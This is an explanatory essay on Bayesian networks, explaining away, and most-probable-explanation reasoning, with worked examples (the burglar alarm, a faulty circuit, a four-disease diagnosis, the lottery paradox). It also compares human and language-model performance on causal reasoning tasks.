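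Holmes doesn't hear the alarm himself and has only his neighbour's call, which the network can treat as virtual evidence that the alarm is ringing. She may have heard a car instead, so suppose her call is 20 times as probable if the alarm is ringing as if it isn't. The call raises the probability that the alarm is ringing from 0.013 to 0.214 and the probability of a burglary from 0.010 to 0.152. The radio report of an earthquake then raises the probability that the alarm is ringing to 0.899, because an earthquake makes a ringing alarm much more probable, and lowers the probability of a burglary to 0.028.

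*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) illustrates explaining away with university admissions. If either ability or wealthy parents can get a student in, then learning that an admitted student has wealthy parents lowers the probability that she is able, even if ability and parental wealth are unrelated in the population. This requires causes that can substitute for each other. If admission required both, an admitted student would certainly have both, so learning about her parents would not change the probability that she is able.

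### Rules that point from the alarm to the burglar

Most expert systems of the time stored an expert's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics, gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1, positive if the evidence supported the conclusion and negative if it counted against it. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. Researchers at SRI International built PROSPECTOR from geologists' knowledge to assess mineral deposits, and its method was closer to Bayes' rule. Each rule had two likelihood ratios, one for when the evidence was present and one for when it was absent, and the program multiplied the odds of the conclusion by the appropriate one.

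A PROSPECTOR-style rule, "if alarm, then burglary", with a ratio of 238 would give Holmes the right probability of burglary, 0.706, when he hears the alarm. But the ratio is fixed, whatever else he knows. When the radio reports the earthquake, the ratio should fall to 3.2, but it stays at 238 and the probability of burglary stays at 0.706. A rule with a certainty factor of 0.7 has the same defect.

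The programmer could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, but that rule would also apply when the alarm is silent and an earthquake has no bearing on burglary. A better patch is a rule that applies only when the alarm and an earthquake occur together. But the programmer then also needs rules for a thunderstorm, a faulty sensor, the neighbour's cat and their combinations, so ten causes again require 1,024 rows.

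Rules in both directions make things worse. Suppose the program contains "if earthquake, then alarm" with a factor of 0.3 and "if alarm, then burglary" with 0.7. Chained together, these rules make an earthquake support a burglary with a factor of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, when it should count against a burglary or at most be irrelevant. To apply the second rule correctly, the program must track whether the evidence for the alarm came from above or from below, which is the distinction that pi and lambda record.

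Defenders of rules had practical reasons. Firing a rule takes a multiplication or two, and a doctor can write one without knowing what else is in the program. Rules also work well enough when an effect has only one likely cause, or when the program will never hear about the others. If Holmes had no radio, the fixed 238 would work as well for him as the network. Speed was a weaker reason to prefer rules over networks like this one, since the messages also take little computation. With a noisy-OR, the alarm node can multiply one factor per cause, so ten causes take about ten multiplications per message instead of a sum over 1,024 combinations.

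A rule that runs from alarm to burglary is easy to write but unstable, a problem Pearl avoided by pointing his arrows from cause to effect. If Holmes moved to a place where the prior probability of an earthquake was 0.1 instead of 0.01, the probability of a burglary given the alarm would fall from 0.706 to 0.237. He would need to change only one prior in the network, but in a rule-based program he would have to find and correct every rule based on the old rate.

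If Holmes accepts that there was a burglary, he can withdraw that belief when he hears about the earthquake on the radio, but like John with the cereal, he then has to undo whatever he based on it, such as the call he has just made to the police. If he uses degrees of belief instead, his probability for the burglary falls from 0.706 to 0.031. If the station later admits that it broadcast an old recording, he only has to restore the earthquake's prior to get back to 0.706.

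### Do people explain away?

Pearl presented explaining away as a common pattern in human reasoning. Someone who sees John stagger thinks that he is drunk again, and drops the idea on seeing blood on his shirt. Psychologists have since found that people do reason like this, but they usually lower their belief in the first cause by less than the network's probabilities imply.

Later comparisons with language models rely on data from a 2017 experiment by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann, described in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025). Forty-eight undergraduates at New York University learned about a small causal system in sociology, economics or weather. In one system, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. Rehder and Waldmann picked topics that the students would know little about and varied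 whether high or low values of each variable did the causing. A diagram of the system stayed on the screen while the students answered eleven questions by moving a slider from 0 to 100. One question was how likely high urbanization was in a society with high mobility and low interest in religion.

A simple measure of explaining away is how much lower the belief in one cause is when the other cause is present than when it is absent, given that the effect is present. For Holmes's alarm the difference is 0.906 − 0.031, or about 0.87. The students' average was about 0.1. They also rated one cause as more likely when they knew the other was present, even without information about the effect, as if an earthquake made a burglary more likely. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists both tendencies among the known errors in people's causal judgments.

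The students' weak explaining away is not clearly an error. Rehder and Waldmann gave them no priors or trigger probabilities, so there is no correct number, and Holmes's 0.87 is not a fair standard. Someone who thinks the effect often has other causes should explain away less. If Holmes's alarm had a leak of 0.1 instead of 0.001, its ringing would raise the probability of a burglary only to 0.086, and learning of the earthquake would then lower it to 0.026, a drop of 0.06 instead of 0.675. The students' other tendency is harder to excuse this way, because a leak makes no difference when nothing is known about the effect.

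In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) gave participants the probabilities. Participants read about islands where three kinds of mosquito carry a disease, Ling fever. For each kind, everyone has a 70% chance of being bitten by an infected mosquito, and an infected bite passes on the disease 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, depending on the kind. On one trial, for example, participants learned that Michele has the fever and that a Mar mosquito, the 50% kind, had bitten her. They then judged whether a bite from a Reb mosquito, the 90% kind, was now more likely, less likely or as likely as before.

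The correct answer is "less likely", but 37 participants chose it on only about 35% of trials, roughly what random guessing would give. They chose "the same" on about 57%. When they learned instead that the other mosquito had not bitten her, they gave the correct answer, "more likely", about 66% of the time. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the size of the change matters. With priors as high as 70%, learning of the other bite lowers the probability by only about 4 points on average, while ruling it out raises the probability by about 16 points. Michele's probability of a Reb bite, for example, falls only from 0.85 to 0.81 when the other bite is known. Many people who answered "the same" were therefore nearly right. The experiment can't settle whether size explains the answers, because it didn't vary the size of the change separately from its direction, and the participants found the task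 hard.

When Michele certainly does not have the fever, the noisy-OR makes the two bites independent, as in the row for the silent alarm. "The same" was the most common answer here too, given in about half of the trials when she had the other bite, but many people still said that one bite made the other less likely. That would make sense if they thought that the two kinds of bite reinforce each other, which the instructions didn't rule out.

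Some results are more encouraging. Hall, Ali and colleagues (2016), in *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning*, found that an earlier result in favour of causal networks could also be explained by participants reading the questions in a much shallower way. Their second experiment, designed to separate the two explanations, favoured the networks.

Davis and Rehder's "mutation sampler" theory accounts for both of the students' tendencies. An earlier preprint of *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* describes it. In this theory, a person imagines a few possible situations and counts how often the cause occurs in them. The first situation has every variable present or every variable absent, and each later one changes at most one variable, with likelier situations favoured. After thousands of steps, the counts would match the network's probabilities. After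 only a few, the burglary, the earthquake and the alarm occur together too often. One cause then seems to make the other more likely, which also cancels much of the explaining away. The theory fitted the students' answers slightly better than a causal network alone, and it fitted best with about four samples.

### Language models on the same questions

Dettki, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same questions as the students, requesting a single number each time. When the other cause was present, Gemini explained away the most, and GPT-4o did so about as weakly as the students. Claude and GPT-3.5 wrongly rated a cause as more likely when the other was present. When the other cause was absent, Claude and GPT-4o sharply raised their ratings but Gemini hardly did, so no model was right in both cases.

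The preprint has a different ranking, with GPT-4o first, Claude second and Gemini not explaining away at all. The example prompts differ between the two versions, and small changes in wording may explain some of the reversal. A single model's answers to these eleven questions are weak evidence of how it would answer others.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, ran a much larger comparison, with more than 20 models. They used the original stories and versions with random strings of letters as variable names, so that models could not rely on knowledge of cities or religion. They also added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. Each model answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. Most models showed far more explaining away than the students' 0.1, and most treated the causes as independent when they knew nothing about the effect. Irrelevant text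 weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was erratic unless it reasoned first. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (2025) reports a similar spread on the original stories, with OpenAI's o3 explaining away perfectly and Flash-Lite not at all.

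Dettki, Wu and Rehder fitted a noisy-OR network to the answers of the models and the students, which helps explain why they differ so much. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, the best fit had trigger probabilities close to 1 and a leak close to 0, as if each stated cause always produced the effect and nothing else ever did. On that reading, if each cause has a prior of one half, observing the effect makes a cause certain when the other is absent and leaves it at one half when the other is present, so the measure is 0.5. The students' answers fitted weaker causes and a larger leak. The prompts don't specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so neither reading is wrong. Dettki, Wu and Rehder warn that the models' stricter reading could mislead them in practice, where unlisted causes are common.

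In *QUITE*, Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) turned Bayesian networks from medicine, car insurance and other fields into text and asked for exact probabilities, so that answers could be checked. Of the test questions, 26 required explaining away. GPT-4 Turbo answered about 37% of all the questions correctly, but mostly failed when it had to reason from effects back to causes or explain away one cause by another. Schrader and colleagues also trained a small model to translate the text into a probabilistic program and left the arithmetic to a solver. It got about 55% right overall and did as well on explaining away as on the other types of question.

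Newer models can do much of this arithmetic themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests Bayesian updating, though not explaining away in particular. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it usually ranked the right hypothesis first but gave the wrong probabilities. With reasoning, it gave the exact probabilities on simple problems. On a harder problem with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro oversimplified when it calculated without code, but matched the correct probabilities when it could write and run code.

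## The faulty circuit: degrees of belief against the best single explanation

Mr. Holmes's network gives him separate probabilities for the burglary and the earthquake, but people who ask what happened usually want an explanation that connects the events. In Pearl's example, a physician reports that a patient has disorders A and B, which because of condition C have damaged organ D. Removing any part would spoil the explanation. Pearl used a small electronic circuit to show that if we build an explanation from degrees of belief, by combining the most probable value of each variable, the result can be the least probable explanation of all.

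### Two suspect inputs

An AND gate's output is on only when both its inputs are on. Pearl puts three of these gates in a row. The first combines input X1 with a signal that is always on, the second combines the first gate's output with X2, and the third combines the second gate's output with X3. The final output is therefore on only if X1, X2 and X3 all are. The gates never fail, but each input can fail independently of the others, and a faulty input is off.

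A technician finds the final output off, tests X2 and finds it on. So at least one of X1 and X3 is faulty. Before the observations, the probability of a fault was 0.45 for X1 and 0.40 for X3.

| Explanation | Prior probability | Probability given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| only X1 faulty | 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27 | 0.403 |
| only X3 faulty | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | 0.328 |
| both faulty | 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 | 0.269 |
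| neither faulty | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 | 0 |

The degree of belief that X1 is faulty is 0.403 + 0.269 = 0.672, and for X3 it is 0.328 + 0.269 = 0.597. Each input is probably faulty, yet the explanation that both are faulty is the least probable of the three, at 0.269. That probability is included in both sums, which brings each above one half.

The same holds at lower fault rates. If each input had a prior fault probability of 0.01, each would still be slightly more likely than not to be faulty, at 0.5025, and the probability of a double fault would be only 0.005.

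The better way of answering depends on the task. If a technician has to write down the complete state of the circuit, her best answer is "only X1", which is right 40% of the time, against 27% for "both". If she instead gets a point for each input she classifies correctly, "both" gets her 1.27 points on average and "only X1" gets her 1.07.

The two degrees of belief alone don't show how the faults are connected. Someone who multiplied them as if the faults were independent would give a double fault a probability of 0.401, and the impossible case of no fault 0.132. The network's tables still contain that connection. If the technician tests X1 and finds it sound, the messages raise the probability that X3 is faulty to 1. If she finds X1 faulty, they lower it to its prior of 0.40, because X1's fault is enough to explain the dead output.

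### Replacing the sum with a maximum

To find the best explanation directly, Pearl kept the network and the routes of the messages and changed one operation. The target is the most probable explanation, the single assignment of values to all unobserved variables that has the highest probability given the evidence. Each node computes BEL* instead of BEL. For each value of a variable, BEL* is the probability of the best complete explanation in which the variable has that value. Before scaling, X1 gets 0.27 for "faulty", because the best explanation with X1 faulty has X3 sound, and 0.22 for "sound", because X3 must then be faulty. The BEL* values need not add up to 1, since each includes only the best explanation for its value.

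In the burglar alarm network, the alarm's message to the burglary node was a sum over the states of the alarm and the earthquake. The new message keeps only the largest term:

λ*_A(b) = max [P(a | b, e) · λ*(a) · π*_A(e)], over the values of A and E.

The pi messages change in the same way, and a node still excludes the recipient's own message when computing what to send it. Textbooks now usually call this version max-product and the original sum-product.

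The third gate is off, and it sends the second gate's output a message about what that implies. If the second gate is off, the third is off whether X3 is faulty or sound. Updating adds the two cases and gets 0.40 + 0.60 = 1, while revision keeps the more likely one and gets 0.60. If the second gate is on, X3 must be faulty, and both methods get 0.40. Since X2 and the permanent signal are both on, the message passes unchanged through the two earlier gates to X1.

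| | Updating (sum) | Revision (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| Message to X1 (faulty, sound) | (1, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |
| Multiplied by X1's prior | (0.45, 0.22) | (0.27, 0.22) |
| Message to X3 (faulty, sound) | (1, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Multiplied by X3's prior | (0.40, 0.27) | (0.22, 0.27) |
| Result | X1 faulty 0.672, X3 faulty 0.597 | X1 faulty, X3 sound |

In the right-hand column, choosing the larger of the two numbers for each input separately gives the best explanation. This works because a common factor can be taken out of a maximum as well as a sum. Just as ab + ac equals a(b + c), the larger of ab and ac is a times the larger of b and c, as long as a is not negative. In a singly connected network, each link divides the variables into two groups. For each value at the link, the best explanation of one group doesn't depend on the other, so each side needs to send only a score for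 its best explanation.

The accepted values can contradict each other until the messages have crossed the network. Before the observations, the best explanation has everything on. When the evidence reaches the second gate, its output switches to off while both of its inputs are still accepted as on. The first gate's output switches next, and X1 last. Some probabilities in the murder case were also out of date for a while, but they were only too high or too low, whereas this intermediate combination of values is impossible.

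When explanations tie, the nodes can't choose their values independently. If X1 and X3 both had a prior fault probability of 0.40, "only X1" and "only X3" would score 0.24 each, and "faulty" and "sound" would score equally at each input. Choosing at random for each input might then give the double fault, which scores 0.16, or no fault, which is impossible. So each node stores pointers that record which values produced its maxima. The pointers at the third gate link "second gate off" with "X3 sound" and "second gate on" with "X3 faulty". A program can then choose a value at one node and follow the pointers to the rest. With the original priors, starting from "X1 sound" leads to "X3 faulty", the runner-up explanation, which has probability 0.328.

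The maximum can be harder to compute than the sum when a variable has many parents. *Implementing a Bayesian Scheme for Revising Belief Commitments*, an account of an early program, raised serious doubts about how practical the method would be in arbitrary networks, and pointed to standard patterns such as the noisy-OR as a way to help. The noisy-OR only partly helps. If the effect is absent, each cause contributes its own factor, so a program can settle the causes one by one. If the effect is present, it can't, because adding a second cause helps less when the first already accounts for the effect. In a conference version of his paper, *Distributed Revision of Belief Commitment in Multi-Hypotheses Interpretation* (1986), Pearl suggested a shortcut that starts with the causes that are already more likely than not, then keeps adding whichever cause raises the score most until none does. He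 noted that this often, but not always, finds the best set.

### A disease both probable and denied

A medical example that Pearl adapted from Peng and Reggia's *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (1986) shows how the two methods react as evidence builds up. Four diseases can cause four symptoms, and each entry in the table is the probability that a disease, acting alone, produces a symptom. The symptoms follow the noisy-OR model with no leak. The patient has M1 and M3 but not M2 or M4.

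| Disease | Prior | M1 (present) | M2 (absent) | M3 (present) | M4 (absent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D2 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

Only D1 can cause both of the patient's symptoms. Without D1, the patient must have D2 and D3 together. D4 causes neither symptom and would probably have caused a symptom the patient doesn't have, so its probability drops to 0.024 regardless of which other diseases the patient has.

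The network has loops, so Pearl finds the best explanation with D1 present, then the best with D1 absent, and compares the two. They are "D1 only" and "D2 and D3 only". Each score is a product of the four priors and the probabilities of the four symptom findings:

- D1 only: (0.01 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80) × (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.00083
- D2 and D3 only: (0.99 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.80) × (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.0072

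The pair is almost nine times as probable as the single disease. Many diagnostic programs of the time preferred the explanation with the fewest diseases, so they would have picked D1. Peng and Reggia found that this preference is reasonable when the diseases are all rare, about equally so, and usually produce their symptoms. Here D1 is ten times rarer than D2, so the two common diseases together are more probable than the one rare disease.

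Now let D1 become more common, say because of an outbreak, with everything else unchanged. To find the degree of belief in D1, we need to know how much more probable the findings are with D1 than without it. If D1 is present, D2 and D3 may each be present or absent, and updating adds up the cases:

- M1 present, summing over D2: 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.7 = 0.2444
- M3 present, summing over D3: 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.7968

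The 0.92 is the probability of M1 when D1 and D2 are both present, and the 0.7 is the chance that D2 doesn't cause M4. The second line works the same way. Multiplying the two lines together and by 0.9, the chance that D1 doesn't cause M2, gives 0.1753 for the case where D1 is present. If D1 is absent, D2 and D3 must both be present, which gives (0.10 × 0.9 × 0.7) × (0.20 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.00907. D4 contributes the same factor to both figures and cancels. The findings are 19.3 times as probable with D1 as without it, and multiplying the prior odds of D1 by 19.3 gives its new odds.

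| Prior of D1 | BEL(D1) | "D2 and D3 only" | "D1 only" | Accepted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.09 | D2 and D3 only |
| 0.030 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.22 | D2 and D3 only |
| 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.29 | D2 and D3 only |
| 0.060 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.32 | D2 and D3 only |
| 0.080 | 0.63 | 0.364 | 0.362 | D2 and D3 only |
| 0.081 | 0.63 | 0.361 | 0.364 | D1 only |
| 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.39 | D1 only |

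The degree of belief in D1 rises smoothly with the prior. The accepted explanation stays the same until the prior is just above 0.0804, then changes for three diseases at once. For priors between about 0.049 and 0.0804, a reasoner who accepts the best explanation denies that the patient has D1, although the patient is more likely than not to have it.

Updating and revision differ here for the same reason as in the circuit. When D1 is absent, nearly all the probability is on a single explanation, D2 and D3 together. When D1 is present, the probability is spread over several explanations. Leaving D4 aside, 59% is on D1 alone, 21% on D1 with D2, 14% on D1 with D3 and 5% on all three. Updating adds these up, while revision compares only the largest with the explanation that leaves out D1. At a prior of 0.06, D1, D2 and D3 are each more likely than not, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.59 and 0.56,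 but the probability that the patient has all three is about 0.03.

After the switch, the mistake concerns a different disease. When the prior of D1 is 0.081, the accepted explanation rules out D2, although D2 still has a probability of 0.54. That probability stays above one half until the prior of D1 reaches about 0.099.

Pearl compared the jump to the way a minor clue can completely reverse a person's view. The network switches back at exactly the same point if the prior falls again, whereas people often keep an interpretation after the reason for it has gone.

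An accepted explanation is easier to put into words than a set of degrees of belief. Pearl showed how a program could trace the strongest messages back to the evidence and generate a report for the doctor. The report would state that, with D1 ruled out, only D2 and D3 together can account for M1 and M3, and that the absence of M2 and M4 is evidence against D4. A doctor can check that reasoning step by step. But the report would be much the same at a prior of 0.01, where the explanation has a probability of 0.82, as at 0.08, where it has 0.36.

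### Effects that nobody has observed

With summation, as in the burglar alarm network, news of an earthquake can't change the belief in a burglary until there is evidence about the alarm. With maximisation it can, because a complete explanation must include whether the alarm rang, even if nobody knows. Its probability is therefore multiplied by the probability of that outcome, given whether there was a burglary and an earthquake.

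Take Holmes's alarm again, which rings with probability 0.965 if there is both a burglary and an earthquake and 0.301 with an earthquake only. Suppose that he lives in an absurdly dangerous street where the probability of a burglary today is 0.45. He has heard nothing about the alarm. The best complete explanation is that there was no burglary, no earthquake and no ringing, so he accepts that his house is safe. Then the radio reports an earthquake:

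- burglary, alarm rang: 0.45 × 0.965 = 0.434
- no burglary, alarm silent: 0.55 × 0.699 = 0.385

The best explanation now includes a burglary, although the only news is of an earthquake. His degree of belief in a burglary is still 0.45, as it should be. The best explanation includes a burglary because a burglary makes the alarm's state easy to predict, while an earthquake alone leaves it in doubt. The explanation without a burglary therefore loses nearly a third of its probability when it has to pick one state for the alarm. If every effect followed from its causes with certainty, as in the circuit, no explanation would lose probability this way, and the unobserved effect would not link its causes.

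Pearl thought that people do not reason like this. Someone explaining a car accident doesn't consider lung cancer just because both can cause death. Pearl also worried that every new fact might spread through unobserved effects until a large network had to recompute the value of every variable.

In the 1986 version, Pearl had hoped that the spreading would stop by itself. A reasoner who accepts that a patient has cancer also expects a hospital stay, but that expectation only reinforces the existing belief that the patient doesn't have food poisoning, so, he argued, the hospital node need not send a message. This argument covers only messages that change nothing, so it doesn't apply to Holmes's dangerous street, where the message causes a mistaken change.

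### The daydreamer

Pearl's counterexample shows that imagination alone can reverse an accepted belief. A man fears that he has a fatal disease, and a test shows an 80% chance that he is healthy. He accepts that he is healthy and imagines ten mutually exclusive futures, such as a trip to the Bahamas or to Afghanistan, each with a probability of 0.1 if he is healthy. Each complete story in which he is healthy now has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while the story in which he has the disease has a probability of 0.2. If he looks for the most probable explanation again, he must accept that he is ill.

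His degree of belief in being healthy hasn't changed, because ten times 0.08 is still 0.8. The unobserved plans send the health variable the message (1, 1) under summation and (0.1, 1) under maximisation. Five equally likely scenarios would be enough for the disease to win, and four would produce a tie. The explanation he accepts depends on how finely he divides each possibility, so if he also imagined ten equally likely ways for the disease to develop, each would have a probability of 0.02 and he would again accept that he is healthy.

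To fix this, Pearl proposed allowing only causes of the evidence into an explanation. This excludes travel plans, which don't cause test results. The rule is easy to apply in a Bayesian network because the graph shows which variables are ancestors of the evidence. But Pearl pointed out that it doesn't go far enough, because for almost any hypothesis one can imagine some observation it would help to cause.

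*What Is an Optimal Diagnosis?* (Poole and Provan, 1990) shows the weakness with a patient whose symptoms suggest flu or, much less probably, yellow fever. Someone adds a variable for where the patient was two weeks ago, dividing the world into equally probable places, one of which is Africa and another a patch of the patient's office. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 places, that the probability of flu is 0.1 in each, that the probability of yellow fever is 0.5 in Africa and practically zero elsewhere, and that the symptoms are equally likely with either disease. Overall, flu is twenty times as probable as yellow fever (0.1 against 0.005). But flu's probability is divided among 100 places at 0.001 each, while nearly all of yellow fever's 0.005 is in Africa, so the best explanation is that the patient caught yellow fever in Africa. The rule about ancestors would include location,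 because it is a cause of the disease.

### Limiting the explanation

Pearl's fuller remedy is to choose in advance which variables an explanation must cover, a set he called the explanation corpus. A variable belongs in it only if it is an ancestor of the evidence and matters to a decision. The method maximizes over these variables and sums over the others, so variables outside the corpus can't divide a hypothesis's probability among many cases. The daydreamer should leave out his travel plans if he wants to know whether he is ill, and include them if a travel agent is pressing him to pay for a ticket. Similarly, if X1 and X2 in the circuit were the outputs of complicated circuits that a technician could only replace whole, the explanation should not name the broken part inside those circuits.

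The result then depends heavily on the choice of variables. Suppose that one disease has ten equally likely courses and its rival has only one. Pearl would compare the two diseases first if the ten courses need nearly the same treatment, but would compare all eleven possibilities if each course needs a drastically different treatment and any error could be devastating. He conceded that the most probable explanation is justified only within a small world that a fairly astute decision maker has already marked out. The probabilities can't determine that small world, so the method depends on a judgment made beforehand.

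The remedy also requires more computation. In a singly connected network, both pure methods take time proportional to the number of variables when each variable has only a few parents. Park and Darwiche (2004) proved in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* that the mixed problem is NP-complete even there, so nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists believe none exists. A program must finish the sums before it takes the maxima, because the largest of several sums is not the same as the sum of the largest terms. The sums can leave a table with an entry for every combination of values of the variables in the explanation.

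Their proof turns a known hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to choose yes or no for each of many variables so that as many conditions as possible on a list are satisfied. In the network, one node picks a condition at random, and a chain of nodes checks it against the variables in turn. The choices that satisfy the most conditions are the ones that make success at the end of the chain most probable, so a quick method for the network would solve the puzzle quickly. In *New Complexity Results for MAP in Bayesian Networks*, de Campos showed that the problem stays hard even in simple trees, but also found a way to get as close as one likes to the best answer in reasonable time if the network is close enough to a tree and each variable has a limited number of values. The network built from the puzzle has no such limit, because its first node needs one value per condition.

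A practitioner might try to avoid the difficulty by finding the full explanation and reading off only the variables of interest. Park and Darwiche tested this on random networks of 100 variables, where the variables of interest were up to 25 that had no parents. At each of several levels of randomness, they counted how often a method found the best explanation of those variables in 1,000 cases. Reading off the full explanation was right 999 times when every other variable followed from its parents with certainty, 333 times with a little randomness, and 100 times with completely random table entries. Choosing the most probable value of each variable separately, which needs only degrees of belief, was right 526, 497 and 817 times in the same settings. So outside nearly deterministic systems, the full explanation was a worse guide to the limited one than the degrees of belief were, although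 those can mislead too, as in the circuit. A search that started from a good guess and repeatedly changed one variable at a time was right at least 962 times at every level.

### When the best explanation is good enough

Pearl named two situations in which accepting the most probable explanation makes practical sense. One is when it is well ahead of the second best. With a prior of 0.01 for D1, "D2 and D3 only" has a probability of 0.82 and the second best has 0.09, so a doctor who accepts the first is probably right about every disease. Pearl didn't say how big the lead must be. At a prior of 0.049, that explanation still leads by 0.49 to 0.29, but D1 is as likely to be present as absent.

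A stricter test would avoid that problem by requiring an accepted explanation to have a probability above one half. Every statement in it would then be more likely than not, since a statement is at least as probable as any explanation that includes it. "D2 and D3 only" passes this test as long as the prior of D1 is below about 0.047. In the circuit, no explanation passes. In a large network, hardly any will, because each added variable lowers the probability of a complete explanation unless its value is certain.

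Pearl's other situation is one where someone must take a definite, final action and all the wrong choices are equally bad. For example, a student in a multiple-choice exam should pick the most probable answer. Pearl also gave the example of a technician's repairs, but there the wrong choices are seldom equally bad, and the choices seldom exclude each other.

Poole and Provan show how much this matters with their own circuit, in which a current flows when it should not. This happens if gate a short-circuits, or if gate b and at least one of c and d do. The prior probabilities of a fault are 0.016 for a, 0.1 for b, 0.15 for c and 0.1 for d. Given the current, they rise to 0.409, 0.632, 0.439 and 0.292. The most probable explanation, at 0.34, is that only b and c have failed. Choosing the most probable minimal set of faults sufficient to cause the current gives a alone. Choosing the most probable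 single fault gives b, which could not have caused the current by itself.

If the technician gains a dollar for each faulty gate she replaces and loses a dollar for each sound one, she should replace only b. This leaves the circuit broken, since b can't be the only faulty gate, but no other replacement would make money on average. If each fault she misses costs ten dollars, she should replace all four. In both cases she needs the four degrees of belief and can ignore the explanations. If the repairs of a and d affect each other, she also needs the probability that both have failed, 0.041, which comes from the network and not from any rule for choosing a diagnosis.

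Poole and Provan concluded that the best diagnosis depends on what it is for. They admitted that going by costs and benefits alone leaves a doctor with no ready answer when a patient asks "what is wrong?". A doctor has to explain a treatment as well as choose it, and a complete account of what is wrong explains it better than a list of probabilities.

Pearl accepted that a program shouldn't report the best explanation alone. He wanted it to include the explanation's probability, the probabilities of the next-best explanations, and how far pending tests might change them. He noted that computing those figures requires an efficient way of propagating degrees of belief.

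## The lottery ticket: whether probable statements should be accepted at all

Pearl's technician had trouble with her circuit because she had to accept a complete explanation, and no complete explanation was very probable. She could instead accept statements individually, each only if its probability exceeds a high threshold. Philosophers call this the Lockean rule, after John Locke, who proposed something similar. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed that the rule leads to a contradiction, however high the threshold.

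### A thousand tickets

*A Review of the Lottery Paradox* describes Kyburg's example of a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. A reasoner accepts any statement that is more than 0.99 probable. Ticket 1 loses with probability 0.999, so she accepts that it loses. She accepts the same about every other ticket, and she also accepts that one ticket wins. These 1,001 statements can't all be true.

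With a stricter threshold, the contradiction still arises in a larger lottery. Lin and Kelly (2012) show in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* that with a threshold of t, any lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets produces the contradiction. At 0.9999, that means more than 10,000 tickets.

Now suppose the organisers announce the losing tickets one by one. A Bayesian network can represent the winner as a single variable with 1,000 values. Each announcement enters as a list with 0 for the announced ticket and 1 for all the others, and rescaling divides the announced ticket's probability equally among the remaining tickets.

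| Tickets left | Probability that a given one wins | Does the Lockean reasoner accept that it loses? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | yes |
| 500 | 0.0020 | yes |
| 101 | 0.0099 | yes |
| 100 | 0.0100 | no |
| 10 | 0.1000 | no |
| 1 | 1.0000 | no, she accepts that it wins |

The 900th announcement raises each remaining ticket's probability of winning by about 0.0001, far less than the last few announcements do. But it lowers each ticket's probability of losing to exactly 0.99, and the Lockean reasoner, whose beliefs contradicted each other until then, at once withdraws her hundred beliefs that the remaining tickets will lose.

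The sudden change also affects what she does. If the prize is $500 and someone offers her one of the last 101 tickets for $1, the ticket is worth $4.95 on average. If she treats "this ticket loses" as true, she turns the offer down. After one more announcement the ticket is worth $5.00, and she buys it. Someone who goes by the probabilities would pay $1 once fewer than 500 tickets were left.

Accepting the most probable explanation, as in the circuit, avoids the contradiction, since one complete explanation can't contradict itself. Pearl notes that in a fair lottery all the possible winners tie, so the rule accepts none of them. But if one person has two tickets and 999 others have one each, the rule makes the reasoner fully accept that this person will win, although the probability is only 0.002. Pearl admitted that he wouldn't bet $1,000 even on someone with dozens of tickets. He defended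 the rule by remarking that people form such convictions on thin evidence, for example about an uncle who has always been lucky.

### Kyburg, Jeffrey and Levi

Kyburg himself kept the threshold and, in *Conjunctivitis* (1970), gave up the principle that someone who accepts two statements must also accept their conjunction. On his view, a reasoner may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose without accepting that they all will. This fits some ordinary cases well. A historian can stand by every sentence in a long book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere.

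But accepted statements are useful mainly because people can combine them in arguments. If each of k premises has probability at least 1 − e, a conclusion that follows from them has probability at least 1 − ke, and in the lottery it can be exactly that low. The reasoner can accept that any nine tickets all lose (0.991), but not that any ten do (0.990). She must therefore track how many uncertain premises each argument uses, which brings back much of the arithmetic that acceptance was supposed to avoid.

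Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, thought that a reasoner could do without accepting statements. To choose between actions, she needs the probabilities of the outcomes and how much she values each one. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single probability is high enough to justify treating it as true in all of them. If a lottery ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, she has enough reason not to plan her retirement around it, but not enough reason to throw it away.

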